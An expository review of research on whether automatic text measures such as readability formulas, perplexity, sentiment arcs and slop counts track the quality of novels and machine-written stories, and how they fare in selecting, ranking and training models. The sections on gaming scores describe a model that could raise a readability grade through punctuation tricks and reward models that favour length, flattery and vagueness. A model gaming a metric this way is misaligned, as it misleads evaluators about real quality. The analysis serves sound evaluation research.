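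Bizzoni, Moreira and colleagues (2023), in *Good Reads and Easy Novels*, tested five readability formulas on the Chicago Corpus. Easier books tended to be in more libraries and have more Goodreads ratings. The New Dale–Chall formula had the strongest correlations, at −0.25 with library holdings and −0.22 with the number of ratings. The correlations for the other four were between 0.06 and 0.16 in size. Average ratings had almost no relation to most of the formulas. The main exception was Dale–Chall, by which easier books were rated higher.

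Dale–Chall differs from the other formulas because it uses a list of words that most American fourth-graders know. If $D$ is the percentage of words not on the list and $L$ the average sentence length, then

$$\text{Dale–Chall} = 0.1579\,D + 0.0496\,L \quad (+\,3.6365 \text{ if } D > 5).$$

A higher score means a harder text. The last term makes small differences between group averages hard to interpret, because a book's score rises by more than 3.6 points when its share of unfamiliar words goes from 5.0% to 5.1%. In Jacobsen, Bizzoni and colleagues (2024), *Patterns of Quality*, canonical novels average 5.29 and other novels 5.08. That gap could arise if the share of novels above the 5% threshold were just 6 percentage points higher in the canonical group.

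Prizes showed the opposite pattern from popularity. Books long-listed for the Pulitzer Prize, the National Book Award or the Hugo Award (for science fiction and fantasy) were harder to read than other books on four of the five formulas. The effect was small. The reported test statistics imply that a randomly chosen long-listed book would be harder to read than a randomly chosen other book about 57% of the time.

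*Good Reads and Easy Novels* also reports a much higher correlation, 0.84, between a book's Flesch-Kincaid grade and the probability that fewer than 100 libraries hold it. This probability is for a group of books of similar difficulty, so the correlation is high for the same reason that system-level correlations are. For individual books, the correlation between grade level and library holdings is only −0.16.

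The way the corpus was assembled could also link difficulty to prizes, even if prize juries ignored difficulty. An easy book can get into many libraries through popular demand, while a difficult one may need a prize or a place on a syllabus. Difficult books in the corpus would then have won prizes more often than difficult books in general.

### Vocabulary and predictability

*Good Books are Complex Matters* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) added lexical diversity, perplexity and sentiment measures for the same novels. It measured diversity as the average type-token ratio of 100-word segments, which removes most of the effect of book length. Bestsellers had high diversity, but books on prize long lists did not. The New Yorker stories, which had lower MTLD than their machine-written counterparts, are another case in which varied vocabulary didn't accompany expert approval.

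Perplexity under GPT-2 was highest for canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates, and below average for bestsellers and books with high Goodreads ratings. Selecting novels for low perplexity would therefore tend to favor popular books over canonical ones.

The researchers also trained random forests to distinguish each group from an equal number of other novels. The forests were right 76% of the time for Nobel laureates, 75% for the canon, 68% for bestsellers and 65% for prize long lists. The researchers don't mention putting all of an author's books in the same set, training or test, so some of this accuracy may come from recognizing individual authors. Accuracy was higher for groups with more books per author: 4.7 for Nobel laureates, 3.8 for the canon, 1.8 for bestsellers and 1.3 for prize long lists. With only four groups, this pattern could be a coincidence, but testing on authors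 absent from the training set, as Ashok and colleagues did, would show whether recognizing authors raised the accuracy.

The label "canonical" also applies largely to authors. If an author appears in the Norton Anthology, all of that author's novels in the corpus count as canonical, including the weak ones.

### Sentiment arcs and the shape of stories

A sentiment arc is the sequence of tone scores for a book's sentences. Unlike sentiment variance, measures of the arc can account for sentence order. Bizzoni, Feldkamp and Nielbo (2024) used two such measures in *Global Coherence, Local Uncertainty*.

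The Hurst exponent, $H$, measures how persistent the tone is. A program adds up each sentence's deviation from the book's average tone to get a running total. It then fits a smooth trend to that total using windows of $w$ sentences, and measures the typical distance $F(w)$ between the total and the trend. The exponent describes how this distance grows with the window:

$$F(w) \propto w^{H}.$$

If the tone of each sentence is independent of the others, $H$ is 0.5, and making the window four times as long doubles the distance. A higher $H$ means that happy or sad passages tend to last. The average in the Chicago Corpus is 0.61, so the same change multiplies the distance by about 2.3. The paper calls this "global coherence", but it concerns only tone and doesn't measure whether distant parts share a topic.

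Approximate entropy measures how unpredictable the tone is from one sentence to the next. For every run of $m$ consecutive sentences, a program finds the share $C_i^m$ of all such runs in the book with nearly the same sequence of tones, counting the run itself. The measure compares runs of two sentences with runs of three:

$$\text{ApEn} = \phi_2 - \phi_3, \qquad \phi_m = \text{the average of } \ln C_i^m \text{ over all runs}.$$

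If half of the matching two-sentence runs still match when a third sentence is added, the approximate entropy is about $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If they all still match, it is about 0.

Average Goodreads ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the Hurst exponent and 0.15 with approximate entropy. Bizzoni, Feldkamp and Nielbo conclude that readers appreciate books whose tone is persistent overall but unpredictable from sentence to sentence. The data are consistent with this, but the effects are weak. Of two novels, the one with the higher Hurst exponent would have the higher rating about 56% of the time. The paper doesn't report controlling for book length, although approximate entropy tends to rise with length. Reversing an arc leaves approximate entropy unchanged and the Hurst exponent practically unchanged, so neither measure can show whether a story moves from ruin to happiness or from happiness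 to ruin.

The table summarizes how the measures differ between kinds of successful novel.

| Measure | Bestsellers | High Goodreads ratings | Canon and prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Lower | Lower on Dale–Chall, little relation on most other formulas | Higher |
| Perplexity | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Lexical diversity | Higher | – | Not high for prize long lists |
| Spread of sentiment | Higher | – | Higher for the canon |
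| Hurst exponent | Higher | Higher | Slightly lower or no difference |

All of these results come from overlapping teams at Aarhus University working on the same novels, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another.

Toubia, Berger and Eliashberg (2021), in *How Quantifying the Shapes of Stories Predicts their Success*, measured how almost 50,000 texts, including films, television shows and academic papers, move between subjects. They cut each text into sections and represented each section as a point, with similar sections close together. "Speed" is the average distance between consecutive points, "volume" is the size of the region the points cover, and "circuitousness" is how indirect the route between them is. Audiences preferred faster films and shows, but researchers cited faster academic papers less.

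High speed means low similarity between neighboring sections, so the film result goes against the idea that more local coherence is better. The relationship seems different for books. Piper and Toubia (2023) studied 2,348 books published since 2001 and found that readers preferred books that travel further but at lower speed. An indirect route had only a very weak negative association with success.

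The best speed may also change during a story. *The Speed of Stories* (Laurino Dos Santos and Berger, 2022) found that films did better if they moved slowly at the beginning and quickly towards the end. An average over the whole story would not show this, because a story whose neighboring sections have a similarity of 0.7 in the first half and 0.3 in the second gets the same average as one with the halves reversed.

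Changes in tone may matter as well. Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024) studied 30,000 films, television shows, novels and fundraising pitches, and found that stories with more reversals, and more dramatic ones, were more successful. A reversal is a point where a story's tone starts to move in the opposite direction. Reversals are closer to plot than sentiment variance is, although a program still infers them from the wording.

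Average ratings can also hide disagreement between readers. A later study listed among Pascale Feldkamp's publications found that readers were more divided in their ratings of less predictable, more complex texts, even after controlling for publicity.

### Surprise in human and machine sentences

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared professional short fiction with machine writing. The human texts were New Yorker stories from 2010 to 2019 and stories from *Tell-Me-A-Story*, a collection by skilled writers in workshops. At each point in a story, a language model generated a continuation of the text so far, as long as the author's next sentence. Sui measured how hard the continuation and the author's sentence each were for the same model to predict, using the logarithm of perplexity.

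Across 28 open models, the author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising as the model's own. The gap was usually wider for models trained to follow instructions than for the base models they came from. On New Yorker stories, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.9 for the smallest Gemma model but stayed at about 2.1 for Mistral.

Part of this gap would appear even if human writers were no less predictable than models. Suppose a model chooses one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while a human writer does the reverse. Both are equally predictable to someone who knows their habits. But under the model's probabilities, the human's choices have on average 6.4 times the surprisal of the model's own, because the human usually chooses the word that the model gives a 10% probability.

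Sui recognizes this problem and also subtracts how surprising each sentence would be without the preceding story. That doesn't fully remove the model's advantage, because the model generated its sentence from its own predictions about the story. Scoring with a different model is a better check, and Sui reports that such a test supports the design.

The ratio isn't specific to fiction either. In a separate comparison, it was 3.1 for both creative writing and essays, and 3.3 for news. Only the measures that take the preceding text into account showed a larger gap for creative writing.

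Sui tested whether surprise goes with quality by comparing it with scores from a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two pieces of creative writing experts prefer. No reader rated the continuations. The average correlation between surprise and these scores was 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for machine sentences, and it was 0.02 for the human sentences in New Yorker stories. Sui concludes that the gap "strongly correlates with writing quality", but these correlations are very weak. With a correlation of 0.07, the more surprising of two sentences would have the higher score about 52% of the time.

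The design may have weakened the correlation, because the reward model scored the new sentence together with the story before it, in passages of 150 to 400 words. A 20-word sentence makes up at most 13% of such a passage, so most of the score depends on text whose surprise Sui wasn't measuring. The weak result therefore doesn't show that surprise is unimportant to readers.

Sui also looked for an optimal level of surprise, beyond which quality falls. For human sentences, about a third of the combinations of model and dataset showed one, on average 1.98 standard deviations above the mean. If surprise is normally distributed, only about 2% of sentences are beyond that point, so there is little evidence about what happens there. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line also explained less than 1% more of the variation in scores.

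### From novels to generated stories

Editors had already accepted all these novels, so they lack most of the faults that automatic scores detect best. Ashok and colleagues also ran a pilot test of whether a program could distinguish highly successful books from unpublished online novels, and found this much easier than ranking published books.

Length is another obstacle, because scores for short texts are noisier. Nearly all the novels in the Chicago Corpus have more than 35,000 words, so chance variation in sentence length mostly averages out. If sentence lengths within a text have a standard deviation of 11 words, as in the New Yorker stories described earlier, the average over 5,000 sentences has a standard error of about 0.16 words. Over 30 sentences, the standard error is 2 words, which moves the Flesch score by about 2 points. That is more than ten times the gap between popular and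 unpopular books on Project Gutenberg.

Approximate entropy fails on very short stories. Suppose no two stretches of Anna's ten-sentence story have similar tones. Each of the nine two-sentence runs then matches only itself, as does each of the eight three-sentence runs, so the approximate entropy is $\ln(1/9) - \ln(1/8)$, or −0.12. A story with the same tone in every sentence scores 0, so it would count as less predictable than Anna's.

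Pooling genres and periods can also produce correlations, as pooling human and machine stories can. For example, thrillers may have shorter sentences and more readers than historical novels, but a correlation caused by this difference would disappear among stories written for the same prompt. *Good Reads and Easy Novels* lists the effect of publication date on readability as a question for further work.

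Jacobsen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on transfer. They compared the novels in the Chicago Corpus with 8,986 pieces of fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters and post online without a publisher. The fan fiction averaged about 11,000 words, compared with 117,000 for the novels. They measured popularity by the number of Goodreads ratings for novels and page visits for fan fiction, and appreciation by the average Goodreads rating for novels and likes per visit for fan fiction.

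| Measure | Popularity, novels | Popularity, fan fiction | Appreciation, novels | Appreciation, fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dale–Chall difficulty | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| Nouns and adjectives per verb | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| Hurst exponent | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.12 |

The correlations with popularity had the same direction in fan fiction as in the novels, but all three correlations with appreciation reversed. The results for novels would therefore have been a misleading guide to what readers would like in fan fiction.

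Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that fans may want different things from a story, or that likes per visit may measure something closer to prestige than a Goodreads rating does. Publishing a story chapter by chapter also lowers the ratio, because the same reader adds a visit each time. If stories published this way are also easier to read, that could explain part of the reversal.

The same score can also have different causes in different kinds of writing. On Dale–Chall, fan fiction scored as harder to read than the novels, partly because some writers used very long run-on sentences. High perplexity may come from an unusual style in a Nobel laureate's novel, but in the experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini it came from a higher sampling temperature that also damaged the stories.

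## Using the measures to select, rank and train

A text measure needs a stronger link to quality when people use it to choose stories, or to rank or train models, than when they use it to describe a text, because they act on the scores and the texts change as a result.

### Choosing a generator's settings

In *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020) used distinct-n, the share of n-word sequences that are distinct, as a stand-in for how interesting a story is. They had GPT-2 write stories from Reddit prompts using nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$. A higher $p$ lets in less likely words. For each of seven thresholds, five people rated each of 100 stories from 1 to 4 for interest, coherence, fluency and relevance to the prompt.

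Across the thresholds, distinct-n had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with interest and at most 0.5 with the other ratings. With seven data points, even 0.75 isn't significant at the 5% level. Distinct-n also rose every time the researchers raised the threshold, so it predicted the ranking by interest no better than the threshold did.

These scores also don't apply to single stories. A typical score for single words was 0.013, which would mean fewer than three different words in a 200-token story, so the researchers must have pooled many stories to calculate it.

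In a second experiment, they changed how the model chose its first 20 tokens. Instead of looking only for a continuation $T$ that is probable given the prompt $S$, the model also avoided continuations that are probable after any prompt:

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T).$$

Distinct-n rose with every increase in $\lambda$, but readers' ratings didn't. Ratings for interest, relevance, fluency and coherence all improved at 0.1. At 0.2, interest and relevance improved further while fluency and coherence began to fall, and at higher values all four tended to fall. Someone tuning $\lambda$ by distinct-n alone would have chosen 0.5, the highest value tested, which readers rated lower than 0.35 on every criterion. DeLucia and colleagues advise against optimizing distinct-n.

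### What a weak measure gains

Suppose someone generates 100 stories and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $M$ be the metric and $Q$ the quality, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and a straight line describes their relation) with a correlation of $r$, then

$$Q = rM + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is the part of quality that is unrelated to the metric. Selecting on $M$ has no effect on $E$, which still averages 0, so the expected quality of the chosen story is $r$ times the expected top score. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect measure would therefore gain 2.51 standard deviations of quality, and a measure with a correlation of 0.2 would gain 0.50.

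A perfect judge choosing between two stories would gain 0.56, slightly more than the gain from using the metric to pick from 100. An editor whose judgment had a correlation of 0.5 with quality could match the metric by reading four stories and picking the best. About 31% of the time, the metric's pick from the 100 would be worse than an average story.

A correlation of 0.2 is realistic, since Tutone and colleagues found a relationship of about that strength between perplexity and rated effectiveness. Noisy ratings may make the measured correlation lower than the true one, and a true correlation of 0.35 would raise the gain to about 0.9 standard deviations. But the gain is measured relative to the spread of quality among the drafts. If one good model wrote them all and they hardly differ, a reader might not notice a gain of half a standard deviation.

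### When more is better only up to a point

The calculation changes if quality peaks somewhere in the metric's range. For example, suppose that

$$Q = 0.2M - 0.1(M^2 - 1) + \text{noise},$$

with enough noise to keep the standard deviation of $Q$ at 1. Quality is then highest, on average, for stories one standard deviation above the mean on the metric. The correlation between $M$ and $Q$ is still 0.2. The table shows the average gain in quality from keeping the top-scoring story.

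| Stories to choose from | Perfect measure | Correlation 0.2, straight line | Correlation 0.2, curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | −0.31 |

In the curved case, choosing from ten stories helps a little, but choosing from 100 is slightly worse than picking at random, and choosing from 1,000 is much worse. The correlation alone can't distinguish the two cases. Even a scatter plot might not help, because only two or three stories in a sample of 100 would score more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is the range that strong selection draws from. The same lack of data affected Sui's search for an optimal level of surprise.

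Training can push a score further still, since a model can learn to write text that scores higher than anything in the original sample.

### Raising a score without improving the story

Readability formulas are especially easy to manipulate. The Flesch-Kincaid grade is

$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

The plain version of Anna's story has a grade of 0.0. Replacing nine of its ten full stops with semicolons turns it into a single 64-word sentence, if the program doesn't count a semicolon as the end of a sentence. This raises the grade to 22.5, well beyond a university degree, without changing a word. Splitting each sentence of the ornate version in two would lower its grade from 6.5 to 4.8, even if the results were fragments.

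A model trained to reach a target grade could learn either trick, since punctuation is much easier to change than vocabulary or plot. An evaluator can make this harder by checking sentence length and word length separately, because the tricks change only sentence length.

Learned metrics have less obvious shortcuts. As described at the start, Durmus and colleagues found that a metric meant to detect faithful summaries largely tracked how much text a summary copied. The problem has persisted in the reward models used to train language models. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which reward models gave too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

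### Leaderboards

Some public leaderboards rank models partly by surface features of their writing. *NC Bench*, from the novel-writing software company Novelcrafter, has a creative-writing category meant to reward text that follows good writing principles. One of its tests, *Bad Writing Habits*, checks for passive voice, clichés, purple prose, weak dialogue tags and words typical of AI.

A model's rank can differ a lot from one writing habit to another. In early 2026, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was first in Novelcrafter's *"Not X but Y" pattern overuse* ranking with a perfect score, but 14th in its *Sentence opener variety* ranking. In the latter, the even smaller Llama 3.1 8B came seventh with 83.5%, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 16th with 72.8%. These rankings may be accurate about the habits they measure, but it would be a mistake to read either as a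 ranking of overall writing ability.

Novelcrafter's *AI-isms* ranking also lists each model's overall creative-writing score. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite came first for avoiding AI-isms, with 93.4%, but six of the next nine models had higher creative-writing scores. The two scores should agree more than independent measures would, because the AI-isms score is part of the creative-writing score.

EQ-Bench, another set of leaderboards, has separate rankings for creative writing and longform writing. According to Surge AI, a data company with a competing ranking, a program based on Claude 3.7 grades the creative-writing entries. A model judge can assess plot and character, which a word count can't measure, but it has the biases described earlier.

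EQ-Bench also has a "slop" score, based on how often a model uses words and phrases that AI overuses. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), co-written by EQ-Bench's creator, Samuel Paech, describes a way to find them. The method has a model write 2,000 stories, then divides the frequency of each word or phrase in those stories by its frequency in human text. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (after removing common words like "against") and 85,513 for the name Elara.

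Readers tire of the name Elara only after seeing it in many stories, so a slop count is better for comparing models than for comparing drafts.

### Slop and the judgment of editors

Shaib and colleagues tested how well standard text measures predict what professionals consider slop. They first asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define the term, and condensed the answers into seven kinds of fault, including irrelevance, low information density, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three copy-editors with at least 15 years of experience then judged whether each of a set of news articles and short answers to search queries was slop overall, and marked the faulty passages. None of the texts were fiction, so the results are only indirect evidence about stories.

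The editors agreed fairly well about which passages were faulty. For each pair of editors, 64% to 80% of what one marked overlapped with the other's marks. But they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement. One editor may be much more tolerant of the same faults than another.

The researchers then trained simple statistical models to predict the overall verdict from different sets of measures. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher slop score than a randomly chosen non-slop text, which is 0.5 for guessing. Measures of sentence structure, such as the depth of grammatical trees and the mix of parts of speech, did best, at 0.64 or 0.68 depending on the statistical method. But for news articles alone, the standard measures (including readability, compression and template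 scores) did best.

Shaib and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding that existing metrics fail to capture whether text is well written, given how little the editors agreed with each other. The table puts several of the study's results on the same scale. Values marked "about" are approximate conversions from the correlations, kappas and error rates in the paper.

| Predictor of an editor's verdict | Texts | AUROC |
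|---|---|---|
| Sentence-structure measures | News and answers | 0.64–0.68 |
| Another editor's verdict | News and answers | about 0.44–0.56 |
| GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini | News and answers | about 0.48–0.51 |
| Trained quality model | News | about 0.65 |
| Trained quality model | Answers | about 0.59 |

The sentence-structure measures predicted an editor's verdict better than another editor's verdict would have. Training on these editors' labels gave them an advantage, but the result is respectable given how unreliable those labels are. The three language models labeled only 3 to 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labeled about 35%.

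### Trained quality models and narrower questions

The trained quality model in the table is the Writing Quality Reward Model, which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu built in 2025. Unlike a readability formula, it was trained on people's judgments of paragraphs. News articles with better scores tended to have fewer passages that the editors marked as faulty. This correlation had a magnitude of 0.48, which is much larger than most of those between surface measures and story ratings.

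The evidence is weaker on the other tests of validity. The correlation fell to 0.19 for the short answers, which suggests poor transfer, although these answers averaged 55 words and so had little room for several faults. Article length could also explain part of the 0.48 correlation.

Another alternative is to ask about one specific property at a time. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 a separate prompt for each of the seven faults in their study. GPT-5 found at least one fault in 80% of articles, and the editors did in 82%. The researchers report a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83, but flagging 80% of the articles at random would give 0.82 and 0.80. The scores therefore give little support to their inference that the model largely agrees with the editors about which articles contain faults. When GPT-5 had to point to the faulty text, its average precision was 0.16 and its recall 0.03.

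Questions about a story's narrative, such as whether a character's decision has a cause earlier in the text, could be more useful than questions about its wording. They would still need testing against readers' answers, and a story can pass them all and be dull. Surge AI makes this point with a checklist for a poem. Knowing that a text is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon is almost no help in judging whether it is good.

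### Measures in training

The most ambitious use of these measures is to build them into training. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, started with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt so that the preferred response becomes more likely and the other less likely. They multiplied each pair's contribution to training, $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$, by a weighted sum of four scores for the preferred response:

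$$\left(\lambda_d\,\text{diversity} + \lambda_n\,\text{novelty} + \lambda_s\,\text{surprise} + \lambda_q\,\text{quality}\right)\ell_{\text{DPO}}.$$

Diversity is the response's average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the prompt. Novelty is the absolute difference between how much the words within a response vary in meaning and the same figure for the other responses, so a response whose words are unusually close in meaning can also count as novel. Surprise is based on perplexity, and quality is the score from an existing reward model.

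Under this method, the response that people rated more creative wins each pair, and the metrics only determine how much the pair counts. A pair whose winner has a total score of 0.9 counts three times as much as one whose winner has 0.3. A bizarre response that people rated below the other in its pair isn't rewarded for being bizarre, which makes the method considerably safer than rewarding a metric directly.

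On the automatic tests, the model trained with a given metric scored highest on that metric, which shows that the training worked but not that the writing improved. In a more informative test, fifteen people compared one-sentence completions of four openings, such as "When I got on the school bus", and chose the more creative one. The model trained with diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four models it was compared with, including one trained with ordinary DPO. Weighting by these metrics may therefore help models write more creative single sentences.

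The test was small, though, with 320 comparisons for 20 pairings of models, or 16 per pairing if they were evenly spread. A model would have to win 13 of 16 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. People saw only the four responses out of 16 that scored highest on the combined automatic measures, so the test doesn't cover typical output. They also judged only creativity. Given the opening "At a sleepover we", the model trained for surprise gave the unexpected answer "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland".

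The results are also limited evidence about stories, because only 1,498 of the 42,058 training pairs, under 4%, came from story tasks, and those used just seven prompts. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. DeLucia and colleagues had seen more swearing, violence and dark humor as they raised $\lambda$. Both methods favor text to which a language model assigns low probability. Unpleasant content seems to fit that description, so rewarding surprise may partly reward shocking content.

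Training a model to avoid a surface fault can also lower the quality of its writing. Paech and colleagues tried to remove thousands of overused phrases from Gemma's writing. Ordinary DPO removed 80 to 82% of them but lowered quality, as judged by GPT-5, by 6 to 15 points out of 100. Another method, which adjusts only the first token of each unwanted phrase and penalizes changes to other tokens, removed 83 to 92% and kept quality within 1% of the original.

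The two methods produced fairly similar slop counts but very different writing, so the count alone would have been a poor guide to which model was better. The gentler method also removed most of the slop without raising the quality score. Perhaps these phrases matter less than their critics think, or GPT-5 fails to detect them. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-5 was very bad at identifying what the copy-editors called slop.

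Developers can also train a model on good fiction without choosing a metric. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, summarized about 6,000 public-domain books into plans, then trained a model to write the plan and the original book from a prompt. They report that the model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. They used human prose as the target because a model can keep a long story consistent and still write prose that feels synthetic, a fault that a coherence score would not detect.

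### Filters, monitors and descriptions

A measure that can't rank good stories can still be excellent at filtering out broken ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are stuck in a loop, and a check for very low lexical diversity catches 19 of them but wrongly rejects 10 sound drafts. That leaves 971 drafts, one of which is still stuck in a loop, and loses about 1% of the sound ones. The check works even if diversity is unrelated to quality among the remaining drafts. DeLucia and colleagues found that very low distinct-n consistently indicated degenerate text, while stories with very high values were of uneven quality.

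The measures also work well for monitoring a generator over time, because averaging over many stories removes most of the noise. If a phrase appears in 20 of 2,000 stories before an update and in 60 of 2,000 afterwards, the increase is about 4.5 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Someone still has to read a sample to decide whether the change is for the worse.

A program can point out patterns in an individual draft and leave the decision to the writer. Tramel (2026), in *Slop Guard*, describes such a tool as "a linter rather than a critic". Linters are programs that flag suspicious lines of code for a programmer to check. A warning that three sentences in a row begin with "She" is useful even if the writer intended the repetition.

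Scores can also describe a story without grading it. Zierstek and colleagues had a language model rate each scene in their books from 0 to 100 for seven properties, including action, dialogue, exposition and pacing, and averaged several ratings to reduce noise. A scene that gets 80 for dialogue isn't better than one that gets 20, but an author who wanted a quiet chapter could use the action scores to find scenes to revise.
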